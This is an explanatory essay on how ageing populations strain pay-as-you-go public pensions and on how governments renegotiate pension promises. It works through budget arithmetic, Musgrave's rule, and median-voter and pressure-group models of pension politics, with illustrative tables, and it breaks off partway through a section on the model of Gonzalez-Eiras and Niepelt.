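# How public pension promises are renegotiated as the number of workers per retiree changes

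## How a pay-as-you-go pension works and what ageing does to it

A pay-as-you-go pension is a public pension that the state pays out of current workers' contributions, not out of a fund built up in advance. Each month a worker contributes a share of her wage, which goes almost at once to people who have already retired. She is left with a record of her contributions and a set of rules under which other workers will pay for her pension decades later. Most compulsory public pensions in rich countries work this way.

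Those rules rarely stay put over a working life of forty years. Governments change the formula that turns contributions into a pension, the yearly increase for people already drawing one, the age at which it starts, the contributions workers pay, or the tax on pensions. Any such change renegotiates what earlier law had promised. Ageing is a standing reason for it, because fewer births and longer lives lower the support ratio, the number of workers per retiree. (Much of the literature uses the inverse, the dependency ratio, which is the number of retirees per worker and therefore rises as a country ages.)

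Every pension system, funded or not, moves output from current workers to current retirees, as Willmore (2004) points out in *Population ageing and pay-as-you-go pensions*. Saving in advance therefore would not free a country from depending on its future workers. Retirees with a pension fund get their share by selling bonds and equities to younger people at whatever price the buyers will pay, while those with a pay-as-you-go pension get theirs because the law makes younger people contribute. Willmore, writing about Europe, called the coming crisis one of distribution rather than output, because forecasters expected national income to keep growing even as the number of workers fell. Ageing disrupts how workers and retirees divide that income.

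### The budget identity

In a year when the scheme balances, the money going out equals the money coming in. Write *p* for the average pension, *R* for the number of retirees, *w* for the average wage, *L* for the number of workers and *s* for the contribution rate, the share of wages that goes to pensions. Then

*p* × *R* = *s* × *w* × *L*

and dividing both sides by *w* and by *R* gives

*p* / *w* = *s* × (*L* / *R*).

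If a pay-as-you-go scheme neither borrows nor takes in outside money, its replacement rate (the average pension as a share of the average gross wage) equals the contribution rate times the support ratio (the number of workers per retiree). This is an accounting identity. In Willmore's example, there are four workers per retiree and the pension is 60% of the average wage, so each worker contributes 15% of her pay. If the support ratio falls to two, the scheme must double the contribution rate to 30%, halve the pension to 30% of the average wage, or combine a smaller increase with a smaller cut.

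Real populations are ageing by about that much. Across the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, there were on average 22 people aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 20 to 64 in 2000, and 33 in 2025. The OECD's *Recent pension reforms* projects 52 for 2050. At those ratios, the number of people of working age per older person falls from about 4.5 to 3, and then to 1.9.

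Under the crude assumption that everyone aged 20 to 64 works and everyone older draws a pension, the identity gives a replacement rate of about 82% in 2000, 55% in 2025 and 35% in 2050 at a contribution rate of 18%. That contribution rate is realistic, since the OECD's *Mandatory pension contributions* puts the average effective rate for someone on the average wage at 16.0% for public schemes, and 18.8% with mandatory private schemes included. The replacement rates, like the percentages in the table below, are calculated from the OECD's headcounts and are not OECD estimates of actual pensions.

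If the government instead holds the replacement rate at its 2025 level of 55%, the contribution rate has to rise to about 28% by 2050.

Economists call a scheme that fixes the contribution rate "defined contribution" and one that fixes the replacement rate "defined benefit". Under the first, retirees absorb the whole demographic shift; under the second, workers do. The economist Richard Musgrave proposed a rule in between: keep constant the ratio of the average pension to the average wage *after* pension contributions. Schokkaert, Devolder and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an equitable and sustainable points system*, work out what follows. Call the constant ratio *m*, the replacement rate *b* and the dependency ratio *D*. The rule requires *b* = *m*(1 − *s*), and a balanced budget requires *s* = *bD*. Putting the second into the first gives

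*b* = *m* / (1 + *mD*) and *s* = *mD* / (1 + *mD*).

With the 2025 figures, *m* is 55 divided by 82, or about 0.67. If *D* is 0.52 in 2050, the contribution rate is about 26% and the replacement rate is about 49%.

| | Contribution rate | Pension, % of gross wage | Wage after contributions, % of gross wage | Pension, % of wage after contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 55 | 82 | 67 |
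| 2050, contribution rate fixed | 18 | 35 | 82 | 42 |
| 2050, replacement rate fixed | 28 | 55 | 72 | 76 |
| 2050, Musgrave's rule | 26 | 49 | 74 | 67 |

As the last column shows, a government that keeps its promise of a 55% replacement rate makes retirees better off relative to workers than they were before, because workers' take-home pay has shrunk. Under Musgrave's rule, pensions and take-home wages are both about 9% lower, relative to gross wages, than they would have been at the 2025 support ratio.

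The table also shows why total spending and benefit per retiree need to be considered separately. In a balanced scheme, spending as a share of the wage bill equals the contribution rate. Under Musgrave's rule, spending rises from 18% to 26% of wages, while each retiree's pension falls relative to the wage. Looking only at spending would give the false impression that retirees had gained from ageing.

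A lower replacement rate does not necessarily make retirees poorer. Even in the harshest row, where the pension drops from 55% to 35% of the wage, it would keep its purchasing power if real wages grew by about 1.8% a year for the 25 years. Retirees would then be as well off as retirees were in 2025, but much worse off relative to the workers of their own time.

### What the simple sum leaves out

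The OECD treats the ratio of old to working-age people as a proxy for beneficiaries per contributor, and a fair one only while retirement ages are stable. Many people between 20 and 64 have no job, and some people over 65 do. Across the OECD, 82.5% of those aged 25 to 54 are in work, compared with 65.5% of those aged 55 to 64 and 25.7% of those aged 65 to 69.

A simulation for Belgium in *Pension financing and individual retirement account* (Baurin and Hindriks, 2020) shows how much employment matters. Belgium had 45 actual pensioners per 100 actual workers in 2020. That number would reach 55 by 2040 if employment grows as the country's Federal Planning Bureau expects, and 61 if employment rates stay where they were in 2020. Keeping the replacement rate fixed would require the contribution rate to rise by 21% of its 2020 level in the first case and 35% in the second. Keeping the contribution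 rate fixed would require the replacement rate to fall by 17% or 26%. Under Musgrave's rule, the replacement rate would fall by 6% or 10% and the contribution rate would rise by 14% or 22%. These changes follow the same pattern as those in the table above, but are smaller.

The figure of 52 for 2050 is also uncertain, and past projections have mostly overestimated births. In 1994 the United Nations, whose projections the OECD uses, projected 2.01 children per woman in the OECD in 2025. Its 2024 edition put the number at 1.46. Forecasters kept expecting births to stop declining at about the time they were writing. If they have made the same mistake again, the support ratio will fall further than the table assumes, but mostly after 2050, because a child born in 2030 would not reach working age until about then.

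Countries also differ widely from the average. Japan already has 54.9 older people per 100 of working age, according to the OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio*. The same source projects that Korea will have 84.5 by 2054, or fewer than 1.2 people of working age for each older person. Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Türkiye still have fewer than 20.

### Four ways to adjust, and who pays

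When the support ratio falls, the identity leaves a government four ways out, and most governments mix them.

A government can raise contributions, which are paid by workers and, at least at first, their employers. Korea, for example, is raising its rate from 9% to 13% by 2033, according to the OECD's *Old-age pensions*. People close to retirement lose little because they pay the higher rate for only a few years, while a 25-year-old pays it for a whole career.

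A government can lower benefits, and the method it chooses determines whose pensions are affected. With a lower accrual rate, each further year of work adds less to the pension, which affects people still working but not those already retired. A less generous indexation rule, the rule by which pensions in payment rise with prices or wages, affects people already retired, and their loss grows the longer they have been retired.

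Raising the pension age changes the support ratio itself, because some people who would have been retired keep working. In the crude 2050 example, about 14 of the 52 people over 65 would have to be working and contributing for an 18% contribution to fund the old 55% pension. The burden falls on people who have not yet retired, who must work longer or, if they stop early anyway, accept a lower pension. It also falls unevenly. After an earlier rise in Austria, the OECD notes, employment increased most among healthy, well-paid workers, while less healthy and lower-paid workers were more likely to look for another way to leave work. Schokkaert and his co-authors raise a related objection to Musgrave's rule, which fixes a ratio of incomes but not the age at which that ratio should apply. They argue that careers should lengthen as people live longer, and that the rule should deal with the remaining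 imbalance.

Finally, a government can bring in money from outside the scheme, through general taxes or borrowing. To keep both the 18% contribution and the 55% pension in 2050, it would need a sum equal to roughly 10% of all wages every year. General taxes spread that cost over everyone who pays them, including retirees. Belgium has partly taken this approach. Baurin and Hindriks show that contributions fell from 75% of social security revenue in 1995 to 63% in 2017, while "alternative financing", nearly all of it from value-added tax, rose from 5.8% to 14.5%. But ageing also reduces general tax revenue. An OECD working paper of June 2026, which RegFollower (2026) summarises, simulates an average loss of tax revenue equal to one percentage point of national income by 2060. Borrowing passes the cost to later taxpayers, who will also have to support the retirees of their own time.

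Which of the four options a government chooses has a surprisingly large effect on spending. Across countries, the OECD finds only a limited correlation between how fast the population will age and how fast pension spending will grow. Italy, for example, faces one of the steepest increases in its dependency ratio, yet its pension spending is forecast to stay roughly flat up to 2050.

### Promises of different strength

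"The pension promise" covers several things that governments treat differently. A 75-year-old is already drawing her pension, has arranged her life around it, and can hardly go back to work if it shrinks. A 50-year-old has accrued rights from 25 or 30 years of contributions but is not yet drawing a pension. She also expects to earn further rights on today's terms over her next 15 years of work, and to be able to stop at today's pension age. This expectation is the weakest part of the promise, because it concerns work she has not yet done, under rules that parliament may change before she does it.

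Reformers often exempt current retirees and people near retirement from pension cuts, a practice known as grandfathering. A simulation by Baurin and Hindriks shows how heavily this can burden everyone else. They held contributions fixed and guaranteed pensions in payment and all accrued rights, with full wage indexation, so the whole adjustment fell on rights not yet earned. To balance the scheme by 2035, workers had to earn no new pension rights from 2020 to 2035, even though they kept contributing. When the simulation adjusted indexation instead, letting pensions trail wages by 1 to 2% a year balanced the scheme from the start. But the gap compounded, leaving 85-year-olds well behind new retirees.

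### Why the contract is called implicit

Economists describe the arrangement as an implicit contract, an unwritten expectation that workers who support the old will be supported in turn. Pension rules are written into law, but there is no written agreement from the future workers who will have to pay, and there could not be, because some of the workers who will support today's 30-year-olds are not yet born.

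Willmore treats pension promises as implicit government debt, similar to government bonds in that people hand over money now for a payment later. But contributions are compulsory, whereas people choose to buy bonds, and a worker who loses confidence cannot sell her pension rights as a bondholder can sell a bond. Unlike a bond's yield, the return on contributions in a mature scheme with a constant contribution rate is set by the growth of the workforce and of wages.

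The first retirees under a pay-as-you-go scheme drew full pensions after contributing for only a few years, and each later increase in the contribution rate gave a windfall to those about to retire. Every later generation has paid in before drawing a pension, and relies on the next to do the same. Schokkaert and colleagues, who want a scheme that makes credible promises to the young, concede in a footnote that in theory there is "no real assurance" that later generations will accept it, unless it also redistributes within a generation. In a 2019 survey that Baurin and Hindriks cite, 56% of Belgians, and 67% of those under 35, were not counting on a state pension.

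Even so, retirees mostly get their pensions. The identity determines what workers and retirees can have in total, but not how they divide it, whether the support ratio improves or worsens. With the population of 2000, the 55% pension in the worked example would have cost 12% of wages instead of 18%. Workers could have kept the difference, or they could have paid the full 18% and given retirees an 82% pension. Some explanations of what retirees receive start with their votes, others with what pensions cost taxpayers and how hard each side presses the government, and others with workers' expectation of being paid in their turn. These explanations disagree about what protects retirees when the ratio rises or falls.

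## The view that pensions grow with the votes of older people

Retirees are a minority of voters, and the majority pays their pensions. Bohn (2003), in *Will Social Security and Medicare Remain Viable as the U.S. Population Is Aging?*, expected Americans aged 65 and over to make up 26% of the voting-age population in 2030, and about 30% of those who vote if each age group turned out as it had in 2000. If workers voted only on this year's take-home pay, they would abolish the pension. Anyone who thinks that votes protect pensions therefore has to explain why so many workers vote with the retirees.

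Many later voting models build on an explanation that the economist Edgar Browning gave in his 1975 article *Why the Social Insurance Budget Is Too Large in a Democracy*. A worker of 45 cannot recover her past contributions however she votes, so she has no reason to count them. She compares the 20 years of contributions still to come with a pension for the rest of her life. A worker of 20 has to count 45 years of contributions for the same pension. The younger worker may well do better by saving the money, while the older one does better with the pension.

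Suppose people vote by majority rule on a single number, the contribution rate, and each voter has a favourite rate and likes others less the further they are from it. The median voter, whose favourite rate has half the electorate on either side, then gets their way, because that rate beats any other in a head-to-head vote. If the rate people want rises with age, the median voter is the voter of median age. As the population ages, the median voter is older, has fewer contributions left to pay, and wants a larger pension.

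Differences in turnout raise the median voter's age further. Galasso and Profeta (2004), in *Lessons for an ageing society*, report that Americans in their sixties voted at twice the rate of those under 30, and that in France the older group's turnout was almost 50% higher. In 1999, the median age was 43 among Americans of voting age and 47 among those who voted.

### A three-generation example

*The political economy of social security* (Galasso and Profeta, 2002), a survey of this literature, sets out Browning's argument with three generations, and its formulas allow a worked example. The example uses round numbers for illustration only, and it includes cases of a shrinking population, although the survey assumes that population never falls.

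In this model, life has three periods of 20 years. People work when young and middle-aged and draw a pension when old. They all earn the same wage, which never grows, and nobody works less when contributions go up. Each generation is larger than the one before by a proportion *g*, or smaller if *g* is negative. Savings earn 80% per period, or about 3% a year. Everyone votes once on whether to have a permanent pension with a fixed contribution rate.

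For every old person there are 1 + *g* middle-aged people and (1 + *g*)² young ones. If each worker contributes one unit, each retiree receives

(1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)² = (1 + *g*)(2 + *g*)

units, which is just the support ratio. A middle-aged voter pays one unit now and gets (1 + *g*)(2 + *g*) units back a period later. Saving the unit would give her 1.8, so she votes for the pension if the support ratio is above 1.8.

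A young voter has to pay twice and wait longer. If she saved both payments instead, the first would grow to 3.24 units by the time she was old and the second to 1.8, for a total of 5.04. She therefore wants the pension only if the support ratio is above 5.04. This requires *g* to be above 0.8, which means the population would have to grow faster than her savings.

| *g* | Young, % of voters | Middle-aged, % of voters | Old, % of voters | Return to a middle-aged voter per unit paid | Result |
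|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 52 | 30 | 18 | 4.59 | The young vote the pension down |
| 0.1 | 37 | 33 | 30 | 2.31 | The old and middle-aged carry it |
| −0.3 | 22 | 32 | 46 | 1.19 | The young and middle-aged vote it down |
| −0.4 | 18 | 31 | 51 | 0.96 | The old carry it alone |

If each generation is 10% larger than the last (*g* = 0.1), the middle-aged get back 2.31 units for each unit they pay, a return of 4.3% a year, and join the old to outvote the young by 63% to 37%. Over a whole working life, the same pension returns only 0.5% a year, the growth rate of the population. Browning thought democracies would choose pensions that were too large, because the deciding voters count only half of the cost.

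When *g* is 0.7, the pension is a much better deal for the middle-aged, and supporting a retiree takes a smaller contribution from each worker than in any other case in the table. But the young are 52% of voters and would do better by saving, so they vote it down. Retirees can therefore lose because they are too small a share of voters, even when supporting them costs each worker little.

When *g* falls to −0.3, so that each generation is 30% smaller than the one before, a middle-aged voter gets back only 1.19 units for each unit she pays. She would get more from saving, so she votes against the pension. Wage growth of 1.5% a year would raise her return to about 1.6 units, which is still less than she would get from saving. The old are 46% of voters and lose the vote. At −0.4 they are 51% and can win without other voters, although a middle-aged worker now gets back less than she pays.

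The defeat at −0.3 depends heavily on treating the middle-aged as a bloc whose members all have a full 20 years of contributions ahead. Real voters are of every age. If the old are 46% of voters, they need only the oldest seventh of the middle-aged for a majority, who are all within three years of retirement. These voters would contribute for at most three more years and then draw a pension for 20, so they would vote for it at almost any realistic support ratio. When voters can be of any age, ageing moves the deciding vote towards someone who is about to retire, which makes the median-voter account much more convincing than the three-bloc version suggests.

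In the example, a middle-aged voter gains from every extra unit of contributions at *g* = 0.1, so she wants the highest possible rate. This does not explain why contributions stay below 100% of wages. In 1989, Robin Boadway and David Wildasin extended the argument to an economy with limits on borrowing. A voter who cannot borrow against her future pension needs to keep enough of her wage to live on, so she opposes raising contributions beyond some point. High contributions may also lead people to work less, which reduces the wages that fund pensions.

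### Low earners and grown-up children

Everyone in the example earns the same wage, but many pension schemes give low earners a better return than high earners. Under a flat-rate pension, a worker on half the average wage contributes half as much as the average worker and draws the same pension. In the case where retirees lost the vote, with *g* at −0.3, she would get back 2.38 units for each unit paid in, instead of 1.19. Any middle-aged worker earning less than about two-thirds of the average wage would get a better return from the pension than from saving. Retirees would win the vote if such workers made up just 14% of the middle-aged.

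Guido Tabellini, in a model published in 2000, combined this redistribution with weak altruism. Workers in the model care about their parents, but not enough to give them money. They vote in every period and do not expect their vote to affect their own pensions. Some still vote for the pension, as an example with two workers per retiree and a flat-rate pension shows. In this example, a worker values a unit of money for her parent at 0.3 of a unit for herself, so she will not give her parent money directly. But if she earns 40% of the average wage, a rise in the contribution rate that costs her 1 unit will cost the average worker 2.5 and give each retiree 5. Her parent's 5 units are worth 1.5 to her, so she votes for the rise. A worker on the average wage would vote against it, because for each unit she paid, her parent would receive 2, worth only 0.6 to her. The cut-off in this example is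 60% of the average wage. Low earners and retirees can therefore form a majority that neither could form alone.

Tabellini himself raised the question of why a government would help low earners through a pension scheme when it could do so directly, through taxes and benefits. José Ignacio Conde-Ruiz and Vincenzo Galasso responded in 1999 with a model in which people vote on both a pension and a general scheme of income redistribution. In the model, the two programmes coexist if there are enough old people and incomes are unequal enough. Retirees and low-paid workers support the pension, while only low-paid workers support the general scheme. If the model is right, inequality among retirees should not affect the size of the pension, since they all vote for it.

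The alliance has weaknesses. Galasso and Profeta's 2004 article notes that less educated people, who also tend to earn less, vote less often and die earlier, which reduces both their electoral influence and the value of a pension to them. More redistributive pension systems are also smaller, whereas one might expect them to be larger if low earners' votes were decisive. *Why Are More Redistributive Social Security Systems Smaller?* (Koethenbuerger, Poutvaara and Profeta, 2005) cites average effective contribution rates for 1995 of 19% in OECD countries with mainly flat-rate pensions and 35% in those where pensions depended more on past earnings.

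They explain the difference by how contributions affect work. Suppose a unit of contributions brings a pension worth 1.2 units, while a unit of savings would have grown to 1.8. If the pension depends on her earnings, a worker loses a third of her contribution compared with saving it, and only that third acts as a tax. A flat-rate pension does not rise when she works more, so the whole contribution acts as a tax. An earnings-related scheme can therefore charge more before people cut their hours, and voters who gain from the pension will choose a higher rate. They simulated votes in eight European countries, with three age groups and five income classes in each, and reproduced the pattern. They also found that the majority for the pension did not depend much on low earners. If they are right, retirees' main allies are workers close to retirement, as Browning argued, and low earners matter mostly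 when the vote is close.

### How large a pension older voters would choose

Ageing has two opposing effects on support for pensions. Having fewer workers per retiree makes the pension a worse investment for voters of any given age, but a higher median age gives the deciding vote to someone with less left to pay in contributions. The three-generation example is too simple to show which effect is larger, so economists have used models with a separate group for each year of age and parameters chosen to match a real country.

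Galasso (1999), in *The U.S. Social Security System*, built a model for the United States in which a median voter aged 44 would choose a contribution rate of 11.2%, the actual rate for American retirement pensions at the time. He then cut annual population growth from 1.2% to 0.78%, the average that the Census Bureau projected for 1997 to 2035. The model's support ratio fell from 5.45 to 4.72, the median voter's age rose to 46, and the rate she chose rose to 13.3%. When Galasso kept the median voter at 44 in the slower-growing population, the rate fell to 8.7%. Slower population growth lowers the return on contributions, which alone would have cut the chosen rate by more than a fifth, but the two-year rise in the median voter's age more than offset this.

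The result is weaker when people live longer. With the death rates projected for 2050, the median voter is 47 and chooses a contribution rate of 11.9%, barely above the starting rate, and each retiree's pension falls from about 52% to 41% of wages. The model also starts from a younger population than the real one, since the United States had only 3.8 covered workers per retiree in 1990. It is also doubtful that a two-year difference in the median voter's age would change the preferred contribution rate by almost five percentage points.

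In a 2004 article, Galasso and Profeta applied a similar method to six countries and found larger effects. The table below gives their results for an unchanged retirement age. The "return effect" is how far the contribution rate would move if the population aged but the median voter did not, and the "voter effect" is the further change when the median voter also ages. The results in the last column account for workers changing how much they work as contributions rise.

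| | Median voter's age, 2000 → 2050 | Contribution rate, %, 2000 → 2050 | Return effect, points | Voter effect, points | Pension, % of last wage, 2000 → 2050 | 2050 contribution rate if workers adjust, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 47 → 56 | 22.4 → 31.3 | +1.4 | +7.5 | 49 → 42 | 39.0 |
| Germany | 46 → 55 | 23.8 → 37.7 | −8.8 | +22.7 | 68 → 55 | 35.7 |
| Italy | 44 → 56 | 38.0 → 50.0 | −1.5 | +13.5 | 74 → 56 | 46.2 |
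| Spain | 44 → 57 | 21.3 → 45.5 | −12.7 | +36.9 | 68 → 65 | 37.5 |
| United Kingdom | 45 → 53 | 14.5 → 33.2 | +4.3 | +14.4 | 76 → 95 | 31.7 |
| United States | 47 → 53 | 9.7 → 21.6 | +6.0 | +5.9 | 42 → 56 | 20.7 |

(Italy's starting point is 1992, before its main reforms.)

The contribution rate rises in all six countries. Spain has the largest increase because its electorate ages most. Even with a retirement age of 65, its median voter goes from having 19 years of contributions left to 8. The working-paper version (Galasso and Profeta 2004, *Lessons for an Aging Society*) puts Spain's dependency ratio at 27 people aged 65 and over per 100 aged 20 to 64 in 2000, rising to 66 in 2050. In the United States, where the ratio rises only from 22 to 38, the return effect is positive. People there can expect to draw their pensions for longer, and for a voter of a given age this gain outweighs the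 loss from having fewer contributors.

In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, each retiree's pension shrinks relative to the last wage even as workers contribute more. Both rise only in Britain and the United States. When workers can adjust their hours, both also rise in France, where the pension goes from 52% to 54% of the last wage. So the median-voter account predicts that an older electorate will spend more on pensions in total, but it makes no general prediction about how much each retiree will get. Statistical tests that treat the two as the same can easily go wrong, as a later section shows.

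A later retirement age leads the median voter to prefer a lower contribution rate, because she has more years to pay and fewer to draw a pension. In the simulations, if Italians retired at 65 instead of 58, the contribution rate in 2050 would be 38%, the same as at the start, and the pension would be worth 74% of the last wage. The simulations do not show that voters would agree to the later retirement age.

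These figures compare two settled states, 2000 and 2050, and leave out the politics of the transition between them. The models also cannot be tested on their starting year, because people's attitudes to risk and to the future were set so that the median voter would pick the actual contribution rate. Some of the resulting values are odd. In the American version where workers adjust their hours, people must value satisfaction a year from now 35% more than the same satisfaction today, before allowing for the chance of dying. The forecasts also depend on population projections made around 2000, when forecasters thought birth rates were recovering.

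Official projections at the time, however, showed public pension spending falling in two of the countries between 2000 and 2050. Galasso and Profeta quote estimates, based on the laws then in force, of a fall from 4.3% to 3.6% of national income in Britain and from 14.2% to 13.9% in Italy. If the median-voter account is right, older electorates should reverse at least some of the cuts behind those estimates.

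Bohn asked whether American voters would keep the pension at all. For each year, he calculated the age at which the value of a worker's future pension exceeds the value of the contributions she still has to pay, assuming a real interest rate of 3% and contributions that rise as needed to pay promised benefits. That age was 38 in 2003 and would rise to 42 by 2030. The median American of voting age was 44 in 2003 and would be 48 in 2030, or 52 after adjusting for turnout. By this calculation, most voters would gain financially from keeping the pension in both years. If Congress instead froze contributions and cut benefits to match, the break-even age in 2030 would be 43, still below the median.

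The pension has a smaller margin of support if voters think they could earn higher returns elsewhere. At a real return of 5%, the break-even age in 2030 is 49, and at 6% it is 51, so a majority for the pension would depend on higher turnout among older people. Bohn suggests that the stock market boom may explain why proposals to replace the pension with private accounts were so popular in the 1990s. But ending the pension would save workers less than its full cost, because many retirees would then need welfare benefits. If 20% of the cost remained, the break-even age at a 5% return would drop to 46. Even voters who would never give up part of their wages for better-off retirees may be unwilling to let poor ones go without, which makes abolition less attractive.

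In Bohn's analysis, however, voters choose between keeping the pension and ending it. Governments rarely propose ending it and instead propose later retirement or less generous indexation, often with grandfathering. A majority that opposes abolition may still accept such changes. The models in Galasso and Profeta's survey also did poorly at explaining reform. Those fitted to the United States mostly predicted that no reform would win a majority, and Galasso and Profeta admitted that the models would explain very little if a reform did pass.

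### One vote for all time

In Browning's model, voters choose a contribution rate once, and it binds everyone who comes after them. Real electorates cannot bind later ones. A middle-aged worker who votes for the pension today will depend on a different electorate in 20 years. If she expects that electorate to abolish the pension, she will get nothing for her remaining contributions and should vote against it. The model therefore assumes that later voters will keep the promise, but a theory of pension promises ought to explain why they would.

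One reply is that repeated votes can produce the same result if workers expect that refusing to pay today's retirees would mean losing their own pensions (see the section on expected reciprocity). Galasso uses this argument in his American model, as does Bohn, and the 2004 article uses it to justify studying a single vote. But the pension then depends on what workers expect later voters to do, so the number of older voters alone no longer explains it.

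Tabellini's model avoids the problem because the workers in it vote for their parents' pensions and expect nothing for themselves. But it works only where the pension redistributes enough to win over low earners, so it poorly explains the large earnings-related schemes of continental Europe.

Political institutions also make pension promises somewhat harder to break. American pensions continue automatically unless Congress changes the law, and Bohn points out that repeal would need a majority in the House, a majority in the Senate and the president's approval. A 45-year-old worker therefore needs only that her opponents never control enough of the government to stop the payments, which is much more likely than a future majority voting to pay her. This protects the pension from repeal better than from smaller cuts.

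Support for the pension still depends on what middle-aged people believe. Young Americans have long told pollsters that they do not expect to receive a pension. In Bohn's model, these doubts do not threaten the pension as long as people lose them by their forties, when their votes begin to decide the outcome. If many people over 45 also came to expect no pension, they would have good reason to stop voting for it, and it could lose its majority even as the electorate aged.

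## The view that pensions depend on cost and political pressure

Each new retiree adds a vote for pensions, but also a cost that workers pay. In Galasso's simulations for the United States, the extra votes mattered more than the extra cost. Other economists give more weight to the cost, or to influences other than voting, such as lobbying. In most of their models, a country can have more retirees without larger pensions.

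If a retiree's pension is worth half the average wage and 1,000 workers share the cost, each pays 0.05% of her wage. Each pays 1.25% with 40 workers per retiree, 16.7% with three, and 25% with two. Going from 1,000 workers to 40 therefore costs each worker little more than 1% of her wage, while going from three to two costs her over 8%. Rich countries now have so few workers per retiree that losing a few more is expensive.

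### A worse deal for the deciding worker

Razin, Sadka and Swagel (2001), in *The Aging Population and the Size of the Welfare State*, show how the cost to workers can outweigh the votes of retirees. In their model, a tax on wages pays for transfers between and within generations. Retirees don't pay this tax and always want it to be higher, so the outcome depends on which workers side with them.

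In a simplified example, the tax funds an equal payment to every adult, working or retired. With three workers per retiree, a worker on the average wage who pays 1 unit gets back 0.75, because four people share what three pay in. Workers earning less than 75% of the average wage therefore gain. Retirees are a quarter of voters and need the votes of a third of workers for a majority, so the deciding voter is the worker a third of the way up the wage scale. If she earns 72% of the average, she gains slightly and the tax passes.

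With two workers per retiree, retirees are a third of voters and need support from only the lowest-paid quarter of workers. But the payment has dropped to 0.67 units, so a worker gains only if she earns less than 67% of the average wage. If the worker a quarter of the way up the wage ranking earns 68%, she votes no and the tax fails, even though retirees needed a smaller share of workers than before.

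The result depends on how unequal wages are. If the worker a quarter of the way up the wage distribution earned 60% of the average, the tax would pass at either support ratio. The example also leaves out the pension she will get when she retires, which would make her more likely to support the tax. Razin and colleagues therefore claim only that ageing can lead voters to choose lower taxes or less generous transfers. They developed the model to explain why countries with higher dependency ratios seemed to have both. A later section examines that finding.

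### Pressure groups

People also influence governments by lobbying, funding campaigns and building relationships with officials. Galasso and Profeta point out that models of this pressure, unlike voting models, can explain pensions in countries without democratic elections.

In the economist Gary Becker's theory, published in 1983 and 1985, taxpayers and the people they subsidise compete for political influence. When there are more recipients, each taxpayer pays more and has more reason to resist. High contributions also discourage work, and as a rule of thumb the resulting loss grows with the square of the contribution rate. If the support ratio falls from three workers per retiree to two, the contribution rate needed for the half-wage pension rises by half, but the loss more than doubles.

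Larger groups also suffer more from free-riding. A retiree who spends a week campaigning for higher pensions shares the gain with all other retirees, so she may leave the campaigning to them. For both reasons, Becker and Casey Mulligan argued in 1998 that rapid ageing would make pensions smaller.

The free-riding argument is weak in a large country. One retiree among 40 million already gains almost nothing from her own campaigning, and that would hardly change if there were 60 million. The argument about cost is more convincing, because the cost to each worker keeps rising as the number of workers per retiree falls.

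Mulligan also worked with Xavier Sala-i-Martin on why retirees are politically successful. In their model, set out in *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, political pressure takes time. Older workers tend to be less productive and earn less, so they give up less income by leaving work, and once retired they have more time for politics. The old therefore gain as a group when their members retire. This would explain why many pension schemes discourage older people from working, which the number of older voters does not explain.

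Retirees can also concentrate on a single cause. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin argue in *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate* that workers divide their political effort between the interests of their age group and those of their occupation. A working nurse may care about both nurses' pay and pension contributions, while a retired nurse can put all her effort into pensions. Workers also expect to grow old, which weakens their opposition to pension spending.

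Comparing countries, Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin found that pension programmes that encourage retirement are larger, and that older people are more single-minded in politics. But large pensions could be the cause of both, since they allow people to stop working and give them something to defend. If free time does give retirees political influence, raising the pension age would weaken that influence, because some of them would be working, and would also reduce spending.

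In a model published in 2000, Paola Profeta showed that pension spending may rise with the share of old people up to a point and then fall. More retirees can exert more pressure, but they also cost taxpayers more and free-ride more on each other.

### A government that weighs both groups

A simple model helps to separate the effect of retirees' numbers from the effect of their influence. Let *ω* be retirees' political weight per head, meaning how much a government values one retiree's welfare relative to one worker's. As before, *D* is the number of retirees per worker, *s* the contribution rate, *w* the wage and *p* the pension. Suppose the government chooses *s* to maximise

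*Dω* ln(*p*) + ln((1 − *s*)*w*).

The logarithms mean that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to someone rich as to someone poor. A balanced budget requires *p* = *sw*/*D*. Substituting this and dropping the terms that do not depend on *s* leaves

*Dω* ln(*s*) + ln(1 − *s*).

At the best contribution rate, a small increase helps retirees exactly as much as it hurts workers, after weighting, so *Dω*/*s* = 1/(1 − *s*). This gives

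*s* = *Dω* / (1 + *Dω*) and *p* / ((1 − *s*)*w*) = *ω*.

The pension is therefore *ω* times the wage after contributions, regardless of the number of retirees. These are the same formulas as for Musgrave's rule, with *ω* in place of the constant *m*, so this government would follow Musgrave's rule if the weight per retiree stayed the same.

The number of retirees does not affect the ratio because it has two opposite effects that cancel exactly. When there are fewer retirees, they count for less as a group, but a contribution of one unit from every worker gives each retiree more. Each retiree receives three units if there are three workers per retiree, and 1,000 units if there are 1,000. This result does not depend on the logarithms. If extra income lost its value faster as people got richer, the ratio might be the square root of *ω*, for example, but it would still not depend on *D*.

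The table shows what the government would choose if it valued a retiree as much as a worker, or only a tenth as much.

| Workers per retiree | Contribution rate, %, *ω* = 1 | Pension, % of gross wage, *ω* = 1 | Contribution rate, %, *ω* = 0.1 | Pension, % of gross wage, *ω* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 75.0 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 97.6 | 0.25 | 10.0 |
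| 1,000 | 0.10 | 99.9 | 0.01 | 10.0 |

In this model, retirees are hurt when the government gives each of them less weight than each worker, but not simply because workers outnumber them. In the last row, raising the pension from 10% of the wage to almost 100% would cost each worker only 0.09% of her wage. A government with *ω* at 0.1 refuses despite this low cost, because it adds up the small losses of all 1,000 workers and counts the retiree's large gain at only a tenth of its full weight.

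In the model, workers do not cut their hours when contributions rise, retirees have no savings, and the government considers only the present. The model also holds *ω* fixed, contrary to the pressure-group theories. Becker's theory implies that *ω* falls as retirees become more numerous. If, for illustration, *ω* = 1 − *D*, the contribution rate goes from 14% to 20% and back to 14% as *D* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.8, the same hump shape as in Profeta's model. The pension falls throughout, from 80% of take-home pay to 50% and then 20%.

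### Adding savings and future voters

In *The Future of Social Security*, Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2007) put political weights into a much fuller model. Their 2008 journal version reports the same main predictions. The weights come from competition between two candidates. Voters care about pensions and also about traits the candidates cannot change, such as ideology. A slightly higher pension therefore makes each retiree slightly more likely to vote for the candidate who offers it, whereas in a median-voter model a small change can decide the election.

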